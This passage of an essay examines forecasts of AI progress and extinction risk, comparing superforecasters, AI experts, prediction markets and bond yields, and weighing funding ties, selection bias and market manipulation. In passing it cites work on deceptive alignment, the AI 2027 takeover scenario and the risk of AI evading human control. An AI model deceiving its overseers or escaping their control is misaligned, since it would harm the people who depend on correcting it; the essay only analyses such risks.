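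### Other estimates of catastrophe

Metaculus had a question fairly similar to the tournament's on whether AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Around 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at about 4%, between the superforecasters' 2.13% and the AI experts' 12%. Their question counted only deaths from AI failures, so it may have excluded deaths from people using AI as a weapon. Their 1.9% estimate for extinction also fell between the other two groups' estimates, but was closer to the experts' 3%.

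Individual researchers' estimates are harder to compare. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, multiplied four probabilities: 65% that by 2070 people can build AI capable of planning and acting strategically, 80% that they will have strong reasons to, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build, and 65% that some unsafe ones will then seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. The product is about 14%. But a disaster could cost $1 trillion and kill nobody, so this isn't comparable with a forecast that a tenth of humanity will die. Carlsmith's estimate for existential catastrophe was 5% by 2070, which is 30 years before the tournament's deadline. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, so someone with the same views should give a lower probability of extinction by 2100.

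No market price belongs in this comparison, because a contract on extinction can't reward the people who see it coming.

### Test scores and revenue

Near-term forecasts are much easier to match, and the outcomes of many are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched its newest panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in November 2025. The institute asks 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy for forecasts roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public have answered some of the same questions.

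In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared some of these forecasts, and others from the past 18 months, with what happened. Todd took part in LEAP and had written about AI timelines for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, so he is also judging his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
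| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

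Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Scoring these forecasts in October 2026 makes underestimates easier to find, because AI may already have passed a year-end forecast that was too low, while one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now suspects was too high. The early scoring can't explain the FrontierMath result, though, where AI beat an optimistic forecast by 62 points three months before the deadline.

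Experts' forecasts were sometimes far off too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 75%, developments that took three months in the scenario took four in reality. However, the scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year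 in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

Lifland is himself a superforecaster, so the project's good record isn't a clean comparison of researchers with forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he ranked first on a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND.

Markets are mostly missing from this comparison because their contracts cover other outcomes. For instance, to compare a forecast of Anthropic's revenue with Polymarket's contract on the company's stock market value, we would also need to know how much investors would pay for each dollar of revenue.

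### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

Crowd forecasts generally do well, though AI progress has been harder to forecast. A study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms found that forecasts roughly matched how often events happened in 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential ones, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

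By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
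|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four outcomes, giving each between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, since the same advances in language models helped with all of them. Treating them as one surprise favours the experts' view by only about 3 to 1, while multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would give about 65 to 1.

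The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected new technology in general to advance quickly. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured from the air, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These were climate experts, not AI experts, but like the AI experts they expected more progress than superforecasters did, and here that made their forecasts less accurate.

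Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumed every trend would continue, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored both rules.

### From capabilities to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. On this evidence, the experts' better record on AI tests isn't a reason to trust their 3% estimate of extinction over the superforecasters' 0.38%. But many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between judging AI progress well and worrying about AI.

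However, such a link would be hard to detect, because people who disagree about extinction often agree about the next few years. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, experts and superforecasters in the tournament made similar forecasts for many short-term AI developments. When the 2030 results arrive, both groups could be right about those developments and still disagree as much about extinction as before.

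In a survey after the tournament, both groups gave higher estimates of extinction risk when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. So superforecasters who decided they had badly underestimated AI would have reason to raise their estimates more than fourfold, but they would still be well below the experts. The gap would widen from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

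The remaining disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. Some superforecasters doubted that AI could reach everyone in remote places or would have any reason to try, and AI's score on a mathematics test is not evidence either way.

The superforecasters' mistakes arguably still count against their views on extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. That assumption contributed both to their errors on AI benchmarks and to their view that rapid extinction was unlikely. But the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, and the resolved questions haven't tested whether such arguments are reliable.

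Not all accurate forecasters have low estimates. The blogger Scott Alexander singled out Metaculus and a forecasting team called Samotsvety, among others, for strong results in his 2023 contest. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed out that both gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this was a tiny sample from one social circle.

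The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, about three years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human researchers.

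## Are markets and forecasting platforms free of incentives and bias?

Bond traders don't rely on grants that they could lose if AI turns out to be harmless. Forecasting platforms are less independent, because they get some of their funding from philanthropies that also fund AI safety research. People who trade AI contracts often have other financial stakes in AI.

### Grants to the forecasters

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, lists five grants to Metaculus that add up to $11.9 million. Four came from its forecasting budget, and one, $532,400 for tournaments, came from its budget for risks from advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, received about $17.5 million, including $1,071,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a panel of AI experts. Manifold, the play-money market, received about $1.6 million from Jaan Tallinn, according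 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each organisation's largest grants were:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | May 2022 | $5,500,000 |
| Metaculus | April 2023 | $3,000,000 |
| Metaculus | April 2024 | $2,750,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | December 2022 | $6,305,675 over three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | February 2025 | $10,080,000 over three years |
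| Manifold | First half of 2022 | $343,000 |
| Manifold | First half of 2023 | $1,241,000 |

The funders were open about their interest in AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, Open Philanthropy hoped its 2022 grant to Metaculus would help people plan for extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. Good Ventures gives a similar reason for the 2023 grant, and adds in 2024 that Metaculus has a strong forecasting record. Good Ventures also says the Forecasting Research Institute's first large grant was for making forecasting a tool to improve policy and reduce existential risk, and that the second pays partly for research on estimating such risks.

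Sometimes the same donor pays for both the benchmark and the researchers whose estimates it might check. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give $1,305,000 to the AI Futures Project and at least $775,000 to METR. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now helps write the AI Futures Project's forecasts, was one of six recommenders who advised the donors in the round that awarded Manifold its larger grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) does not list who backed each grant.

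It's hard to see how this money would directly change a forecast. Metaculus users don't work for Open Philanthropy, and they score worse if they report a probability they don't believe. A funder could have more influence over which questions a platform asks, how it words them and whom it recruits. Wording matters for questions about extinction, where asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the public's estimates about a millionfold. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself published that result, which does little to help anyone who wants the public's estimates to look alarming.

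Forecasting grants have recently become more closely linked to AI risk. By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made 31 forecasting grants worth over $44 million. Its *Request for Proposals* records that in February 2026 it announced it was winding down its separate forecasting fund. It still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. A platform that wants money from that fund now has more reason to ask questions about AI, though not necessarily to produce alarming forecasts.

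The donors also have financial interests that favor low risk estimates. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Investors in an AI company have no obvious financial reason to prefer high risk estimates, even if they worry about AI.

### A prize for disagreeing

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy launched a contest for arguments that could change its views on AI, and it received 135 entries. According to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, went to the January 2023 post about interest rates. Open Philanthropy thus rewarded an argument against short timelines, including those of its own employee Ajeya Cotra.

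Several other winning entries also argued for less worry about AI risk, including David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and Michael Cohen's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft calls "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

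This is some evidence that the funder tolerates disagreement, but the prizes cost it little. The six contest prizes and the separate award totaled $300,000, less than 0.1% of the estimated $400 million the philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2025. Schukraft also points out that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected.

The institute's later funding is more convincing evidence. After the institute published the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, Open Philanthropy gave it $10.08 million, 60% more than its previous three-year funding. A funder that punished reassuring findings would probably not have increased its support.

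The contest did create an incentive, since an economist could win $50,000 by telling a worried philanthropy that it was wrong. In the interest-rate post, *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also offer a suggestion for readers who reject their main argument. If markets are underestimating AI, they suggest, philanthropists can borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety. They call their argument the best existing outside evidence on AI timelines, but also only one of several models that people should consider.

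### Who agrees to forecast

The organisers of the 2022 tournament advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common subject, and asked applicants initial questions about their views on existential risk. So it isn't surprising that so many of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups.

Manifold has even closer ties to people who worry about AI. It has held its annual conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue owned by Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone also runs LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists both Tallinn and Moskovitz as sources of Lightcone's 2026 funding. A trader who spends time in these circles could absorb their views without receiving money from either donor.

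Surveys that invite a whole field can also attract a skewed group of respondents. Only 17% of the machine learning researchers invited to the 2022 survey replied. At least half of those who answered the question on extinction or permanent disempowerment gave a chance of 10% or more. Among everyone invited, the share who would have given such an answer could range from about 8.5%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower figure, to over 90%, if none would have. The true share is surely somewhere in between, but the survey alone doesn't show where.

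*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the effects of question wording and of numbers that respondents have already seen. It suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may help because it surveys the same experts repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people have answered. Repeated surveys don't correct selection bias if the experts who joined the panel were unusual to begin with.

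Superforecasters may lean in the opposite direction, towards probabilities that are too low, because of how organisers select them. Suppose a contest asks about many dramatic events, each with a 5% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 5%, and another always says 2%. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.0475 and 0.0484, so the accurate forecaster does better by only 0.0009 per question on average. Over 13 questions, there is about an even chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 2% wins.

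The accurate forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after roughly 850 independent questions. Someone who says 20% when the true chance is 50% would fall that far behind within about 45. Selecting people by their scores therefore works well for ordinary uncertainty but could let through many people who underestimate rare upheavals by half or more.

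These forms of selection don't prove that either group is wrong about AI. People may attend effective altruism meetups because they have studied AI and found good reasons to worry, and a habit of predicting little change is often sensible. We can't tell which group is biased on extinction without knowing the actual risk.

### Traders with something else at stake

People who own AI shares can have a reason to trade AI contracts even if they think the price is right. For example, an OpenAI employee with $2 million in company shares might expect them to soar if the company announces AGI. She could insure herself against no announcement by buying No on an AGI contract. If she spent 1% of her wealth on this insurance, her $20,000 order would be more than twice the $9,000 in open offers on Polymarket's contract in June 2026. The price of Yes would drop, although she had learned nothing new about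 AGI.

Other traders should then buy Yes and push the price back up. But if the contract pays out years from now, the discount may not compensate them for tying up their money. Workers who buy Yes in case AI takes their jobs would push the price up.

Bond markets are much too large for one employee to move prices, but investors may buy bonds for reasons other than their forecasts. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. Many wealthy investors own AI shares, directly or through index funds, and may want government bonds that will hold their value if the AI boom ends. If so, they would accept lower yields on those bonds, and the yields would understate how much they expect from AI.

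A bond's price combines a forecast with investors' desire for insurance, and separating the two requires another economic model. Bond traders still have a reason to forecast accurately, because an investor who underestimates future interest rates loses money on long-term bonds.

### Trading on company secrets

Some traders know more than the public about AI companies' plans. WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. Insiders may also have caused the early movement in the market on GPT-5's release date, though a leak or good guesswork could explain that too.

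Insider trading is unfair to the people on the other side of the trade, but it can make prices more accurate. Hanson wanted markets to reward people for revealing what they know, and an employee who has seen the launch calendar knows a lot about the launch date. Other traders may stop participating, though, if they expect to lose money to insiders. A market could then be very accurate in the last few days before a product release and thinly traded the rest of the time.

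An insider may also be able to change the outcome. If a contract pays when OpenAI announces AGI, someone who writes the company's announcements could help bring one about. This is less of a problem for contracts on a measurable result, such as a test score, although companies also choose when to submit their models for testing.

An employee of an AI company may know that a new model performs well, or that it behaved badly in testing, without having any special ability to predict whether its successors will kill everyone. Trades by such employees therefore don't add inside information about extinction risk to market prices.

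### Moving the price on purpose

A person might pay to distort the price of an AI contract to influence how other people react. A campaigner could buy Yes on a disaster contract to make a news story sound more urgent, or a company's supporter could sell Yes to make regulation seem unnecessary. At the amounts traded in 2026, this could cost less than an advertising campaign.

Experiments disagree about how well traders can manipulate prices. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some participants an incentive to distort prices. Prices stayed as accurate as before because the other traders adjusted the offers they would accept. Would-be manipulators can even help a market, since better-informed traders can profit by trading against them.

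But those participants knew that manipulation was possible and had nothing else to do. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested manipulation in live markets by placing trades that randomly moved prices in 817 markets on Manifold. Prices partly recovered, but the effect was still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate when they had more traders, more trading, and an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price.

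Manifold's users traded with play money, so they had less reason to correct mistakes than traders on Kalshi or Polymarket. Still, contracts on AGI have all the features that made manipulation easier. They attract few traders and little money, and nobody publishes an authoritative probability that OpenAI will announce AGI. Election markets have many traders and daily polls, so they are a poor guide to how quickly an AGI contract would recover from manipulation.

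Few people could distort Treasury yields this way. The main exception is the US government, whose buybacks may already hold yields down for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Fake trades and real partners

Wash trading can also make a market look better informed than it is by inflating its trading volume. In wash trading, someone trades with themselves through several accounts, often to earn rewards that an exchange gives its busiest users. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of Polymarket accounts that traded mostly with each other. They estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of the exchange's volume over three years, and close to 60% in one week of December 2024.

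Wash trades make trading volume a bad measure of how much thought has gone into the price, though they don't necessarily move the price, because the same person is buying and selling. If a quarter of the $78,000 traded on Polymarket's AGI contract was fake, only about $58,000 would be real trading, but nobody has shown that this average applies to that contract.

The exchanges have commercial interests too. They mostly earn money when people trade, so they benefit from exciting contracts and frequent news, whichever way the price moves. In June 2025, Polymarket became the official prediction-market partner of X, a social network then owned by the AI company xAI. The partnership could affect which contracts the exchange promotes. But to influence a price, the exchange would have to trade against its own customers or change how a contract settles, and either would put a lucrative business at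 risk.

### Everyone reads the same reports

Even traders who have no connection to AI companies often learn about AI from the companies and researchers whose estimates the market is supposed to check.

Forecasters can find it difficult to avoid relying on evidence that AI companies control. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much the company's progress has sped up. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore could not check most of the strongest evidence for the estimate. The AI Futures Project nevertheless made it the main reason for expecting a superhuman AI researcher sooner.

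If METR's estimate is too high, traders who trust it will make the same mistake as the AI Futures Project, and the market will seem to confirm the project's forecast. If the estimate is too low, both the traders and the project will be too complacent. The redactions may be justified, but they make errors in the estimate harder to find.

Independent organisations can help, but many have financial ties of their own. Epoch AI, whose data many forecasters use, has contracts with hardware, energy and investment firms as well as AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz also support it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $807,000 from Tallinn in 2026 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. These ties do not show that the data or reporting is wrong, but an investor who consults a dataset, a news article and an expert forecast may not have three independently funded sources.

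Pooling more forecasts doesn't remove a shared error. Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares, with a standard deviation of s, and an independent personal part, with a standard deviation of e. The error in the average of n forecasts then has a standard deviation of

√(s² + e²/n).

If the shared part of forecasters' error is 8 percentage points and the personal part is 12, one forecast has a typical error of about 14 points. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces this to 8.1, and averaging 10,000 only to 8.0. Financial incentives can make people work harder to find a shared error, but they can't reveal data that a company has kept secret.

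Investors have some evidence of their own. A bank that uses AI can see whether it saves money, and a chipmaker knows how many chips its customers order. This evidence can test claims about capabilities and growth fairly well. It's much less useful for judging whether a future AI would evade human control, because most of the relevant experiments come from AI companies, government institutes and safety researchers. Markets are therefore least independent of these organisations when estimating the risk of losing control of AI, which is the estimate people most want checked.

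### Hype and the unprecedented

People can make the same mistake without sharing a source or a funder. In the summer of 2023, a claim that researchers had found a room-temperature superconductor spread through the news. The claim's probability on prediction markets peaked above 40%, then fell to between 5% and 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) argues that the markets followed media excitement while the best physicists its author knew remained sceptical.

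A price of 40% can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. But the author bet against the superconductor while the markets were still open, putting $100 on Kalshi and 10,000 units of play money on Manifold. He would have bet more on Kalshi if depositing money hadn't taken so long. This is one person's account of a bet he won, but it suggests how a market price can fail to reflect expert opinion that anyone could get by asking.

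Herding can also lead a crowd to underestimate a risk. A Metaculus user with no special knowledge of AI can copy the crowd's forecast and expect to score about as well as the crowd. Copying is sensible for the user, but it adds no information and makes agreement look stronger than it is. If the first forecasters dismiss a danger, later ones may do the same without assessing it themselves.

Another habit may distort long-range AI forecasts. People have often predicted that AGI would arrive in about 15 to 25 years, whatever the year. A survey published in 2018 gave a median date of 2061, and the equivalent 2023 survey gave 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether this change reflects real evidence or the old habit. The later forecast was 24 years away, within the usual range, but the earlier one was 43 years away. Respondents therefore can't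 simply have kept AGI at a constant distance, though habit may still have influenced the later date.

Nobody has a good way to correct for these habits when an event has no precedent. Investors may have reacted a few weeks late even to COVID-19, which was a familiar kind of danger. Karger and colleagues accept that skilled forecasters can only do so much with rare or unprecedented events. The people most worried about AI face the same limits, since they have no previous takeover to learn from either.

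### No motive to lean, but a lean anyway

A forecast can be badly biased even when the forecasters have no incentive to favor one answer. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no obvious reason to want slow AI progress, and they lost points if they underestimated it. They still underestimated it by more than the experts did, even though the experts had more ties to effective altruism.

That record covers only a few related questions, and it doesn't make the experts neutral. But it shows why a list of grants is not enough to measure bias. A grant may give someone a reason to exaggerate without changing their answer, and a forecaster with no such reason may still be biased because they have learned to expect too little change.

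People can correct for a bias when it appears across many resolved questions. Someone trading cheap contracts on Kalshi can look up how often such contracts have paid out and discount their prices accordingly. No similar record exists for AI extinction, so nobody could work out how far to adjust a trader's estimate, or in which direction, even if the trader had no stake in AI.

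## What can a gap between markets and researchers show about funding bias?

The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for AI beating top experts before 2028 is 50%, while Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by then stood at 26 cents on Solflare. A critic might call all 24 points of the gap exaggeration by people who live on donations, but a gap like this is the sum of several things:

researchers' estimate − market price = (researchers' bias − market's bias) + difference in information + difference in questions.

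Part of the gap between researchers and traders exists because they answer different questions. This part is how far apart two unbiased people with the same evidence would be if one answered the researchers' question and the other answered the traders'. Another part exists because researchers and traders have different information. It is how much further apart the same two people would be if one had only the researchers' evidence and the other had only the traders'. The rest of the gap is bias on one side or the other.

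We can observe only the total, and many combinations add up to 24. These three fit equally well:

| Explanation | Researchers' bias | Market's bias | Information | Questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed researchers | +24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Complacent market | 0 | −24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Mismatched questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | +24 | 24 |

Each event has a 26% chance if the researchers are too alarmed, or a 50% chance if the market is too complacent. In the second case, the cost of tying up money until the end of 2027 could explain only about two points of the 24-point gap at 5% interest, so most of the market's error would have to come from mistaken traders or too little money in the contract.

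The mismatch between the two questions is an equally plausible explanation. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of beating top experts before 2028, and OpenAI would announce AGI only if that happened, and then only 52% of the time. The chance of an announcement would be 26%, and both estimates could be correct. Some of the actual gap must also come from differences in information, since the researchers made their forecast seven months after the traders.

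Both groups could also be underestimating the risk, even though the researchers look alarmed compared with the market. If both events have a 60% chance, the researchers' estimate is ten points too low and the market's is 34 points too low. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out bias either, because traders who copy the researchers' estimates also copy any bias in them.

Organisers can remove some of these unknowns by asking everyone the same question on the same day and giving them the same evidence. That still leaves the difference between the researchers' bias and the market's, which isn't enough to work out the size of either bias.

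### Two groups and one market

Comparing two groups of researchers whose funders have opposite interests gets around part of this problem. Call the average estimate of researchers on philanthropic grants G, the average estimate of AI company staff C, and the market price M. If they all answer the same question, then

(G − M) − (C − M) = G − C.

The market price cancels out when we compare how far two groups' estimates are from it. Suppose the grantees put the chance of some AI disaster at 20% and the company staff put it at 4%. If the market price is 6%, the grantees are 14 points above it and the staff are 2 points below. If the price is 18%, the grantees are 2 points above it and the staff are 14 points below. The groups are 16 points apart in both cases, as they would be if no market existed.

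A market is therefore not needed to find out whether the two groups disagree, so its bias can't affect that comparison. It is needed only to judge which group is biased. A market at 6% would make the grantees look alarmed, while one at 18% would make the company staff look complacent. For this purpose, a biased market is worse than no benchmark because it can make the wrong group look biased. If the unbiased answer is 18% but the traders' bias lowers the market's estimate to 6%, the grantees will look alarmed when the company staff are in fact complacent.

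A neutral benchmark is also the only way to find a bias that both groups share. Grantees might exaggerate what AI can do because donors give more when AI seems dangerous, and company staff might do so because investors put in more when it seems powerful. If both groups' estimates are ten points too high, the difference between them, G − C, stays the same.

Some of the 16 points could also come from information, because company staff see models and test results that outsiders don't.

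### Who takes the job

A difference in estimates could correlate perfectly with funding even if money changed nobody's mind. Suppose 1,000 people could work on AI safety. A hundred of them put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 1%, so the average is 2.9%. Half of the worried people take safety jobs, along with ten of the others. The average among the 60 people in the field is now 16.8%, although none of them changed their estimate.

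Funders can strengthen this effect by looking for people who already agree with them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors prescribed the drugs widely in the 1980s because they expected them to prevent heart attacks. A large trial later showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die, and by one estimate they killed at least tens of thousands of people.

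Researchers had disagreed from the beginning about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth, whose views did not change after he received their money. Robert Winkle had shared Morganroth's enthusiasm, but when Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published more, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's panels. Their method became standard even among people with no industry money.

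Holman and Bruner then simulated 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. The researchers use different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better. They all update rationally on the results, and money never sways them. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favours the worse treatment, and productive researchers train more of the newcomers, who inherit their methods. The more the company spends, the less likely the community is to settle on the better treatment. The company has no such effect if everyone starts with the same method, because it can't favour one method over another.

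Holman and Bruner find that adding an independent funder can make the distortion worse unless that funder follows extra rules. If it supports the most productive researchers, it will support many whose productivity the company paid for. One rule Holman and Bruner consider is to ignore company-funded work when judging applicants.

The same thing could happen in either direction with AI. Philanthropies might support people whose methods tend to find danger, while companies might hire people whose safety tests are easy to pass. In both cases, an individual could truthfully say that the money had not affected their views, but the field's average view could still differ substantially from that of a wider group of equally informed people.

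Separating selection from influence requires asking people for estimates before they get funding and again afterwards. If selection explains the gap, people who later get grants will already be more worried than others, but if influence explains it, their estimates will rise after they get the money.

A study also needs to compare grantees with similar people who received no money, because everyone's views of AI keep changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, on a scale up to 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. In a study that followed only new grantees over those months, this general shift could easily have looked like the effect of a grant.

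### Control topics

Some people expect disaster or rapid change in every field, so their gap with the market on AI may not be specific to AI. To check, researchers can compare the same people's forecasts with the same market's prices on control topics, in which the funder has no stake, and subtract that gap from the gap on AI. If grantees are 12 points above the market on AI harms and nine points above it on aircraft accidents and food recalls, only three points are specific to AI.

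This subtraction removes any bias, including the market's, that is equally strong on both kinds of topic, but it leaves any market bias specific to AI, such as one caused by traders who own AI shares.

In the 2022 tournament, experts expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology as well as AI. Some of the gap on AI may therefore be an ordinary difference between specialists and generalists, which is why controls are useful. A proper control would ask the same experts about both subjects, but the tournament didn't do this.

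The best control topics are about as hard to predict as AI harms and matter to none of the funders. Pandemics are a poor control for Coefficient Giving's grantees because that funder also worries about engineered pathogens. Subjects with daily statistics are too easy because anyone can look up the figures, which leaves little room for bias.

### Questions that resolve soon

Once an outcome is known, forecasts can be checked against it instead of against a market that may itself be biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

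A survey of this kind has already tested whether worried people exaggerate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts by 421 people, mostly recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of a site called AI Digest. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. These were some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

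| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its rating of biological, chemical and similar risks to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

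These forecasters underestimated hacking ability, biological risk and revenue, whereas a general habit of alarm should have made their forecasts too high. They did clearly overestimate how many other people would come to share their concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

The survey is better evidence about worry than about funding, because few of the forecasters are likely to have depended on grants. The nearest equivalent for a group that depends on donations is the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the scenario had predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. One scenario from one group can't show whether donations influenced that prediction.

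A good record on short-term questions also doesn't rule out exaggeration about 2100, because people may be careful only when someone will soon check their forecasts.

### Benchmarks that lean in opposite directions

Without a neutral benchmark, two biased ones may be enough to check researchers' estimates if we know which way each leans. Suppose one that leans low gives a 1% chance of some disaster, and one that leans high gives 12%. The unbiased answer must be between them. Researchers who say 20% are therefore at least eight points too high, but we can't tell whether an estimate of 6% is too high, too low or right.

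It is hard to know in which direction each benchmark is wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive from five kinds of expert, and finds that each kind has different weaknesses and none is especially reliable. All five had moved their forecasts earlier in recent years, which suggests they had been making a similar mistake or reacting to the same news. Benchmarks that move together like this can easily all be wrong in the same direction.

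The direction in which a group leans can also change. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AGI later than experts did. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel expected AGI in 2047, slightly before the median expert's 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The panels and definitions differ, but anyone who still assumed that superforecasters expect slower progress than experts would have been wrong about the direction of the difference.

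### Betting on whether a study will replicate

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rest partly on experiments, which other scientists can repeat without waiting for a catastrophe. Prediction markets on whether these experiments will replicate are the closest thing to a tested method for checking researchers' claims with bets.

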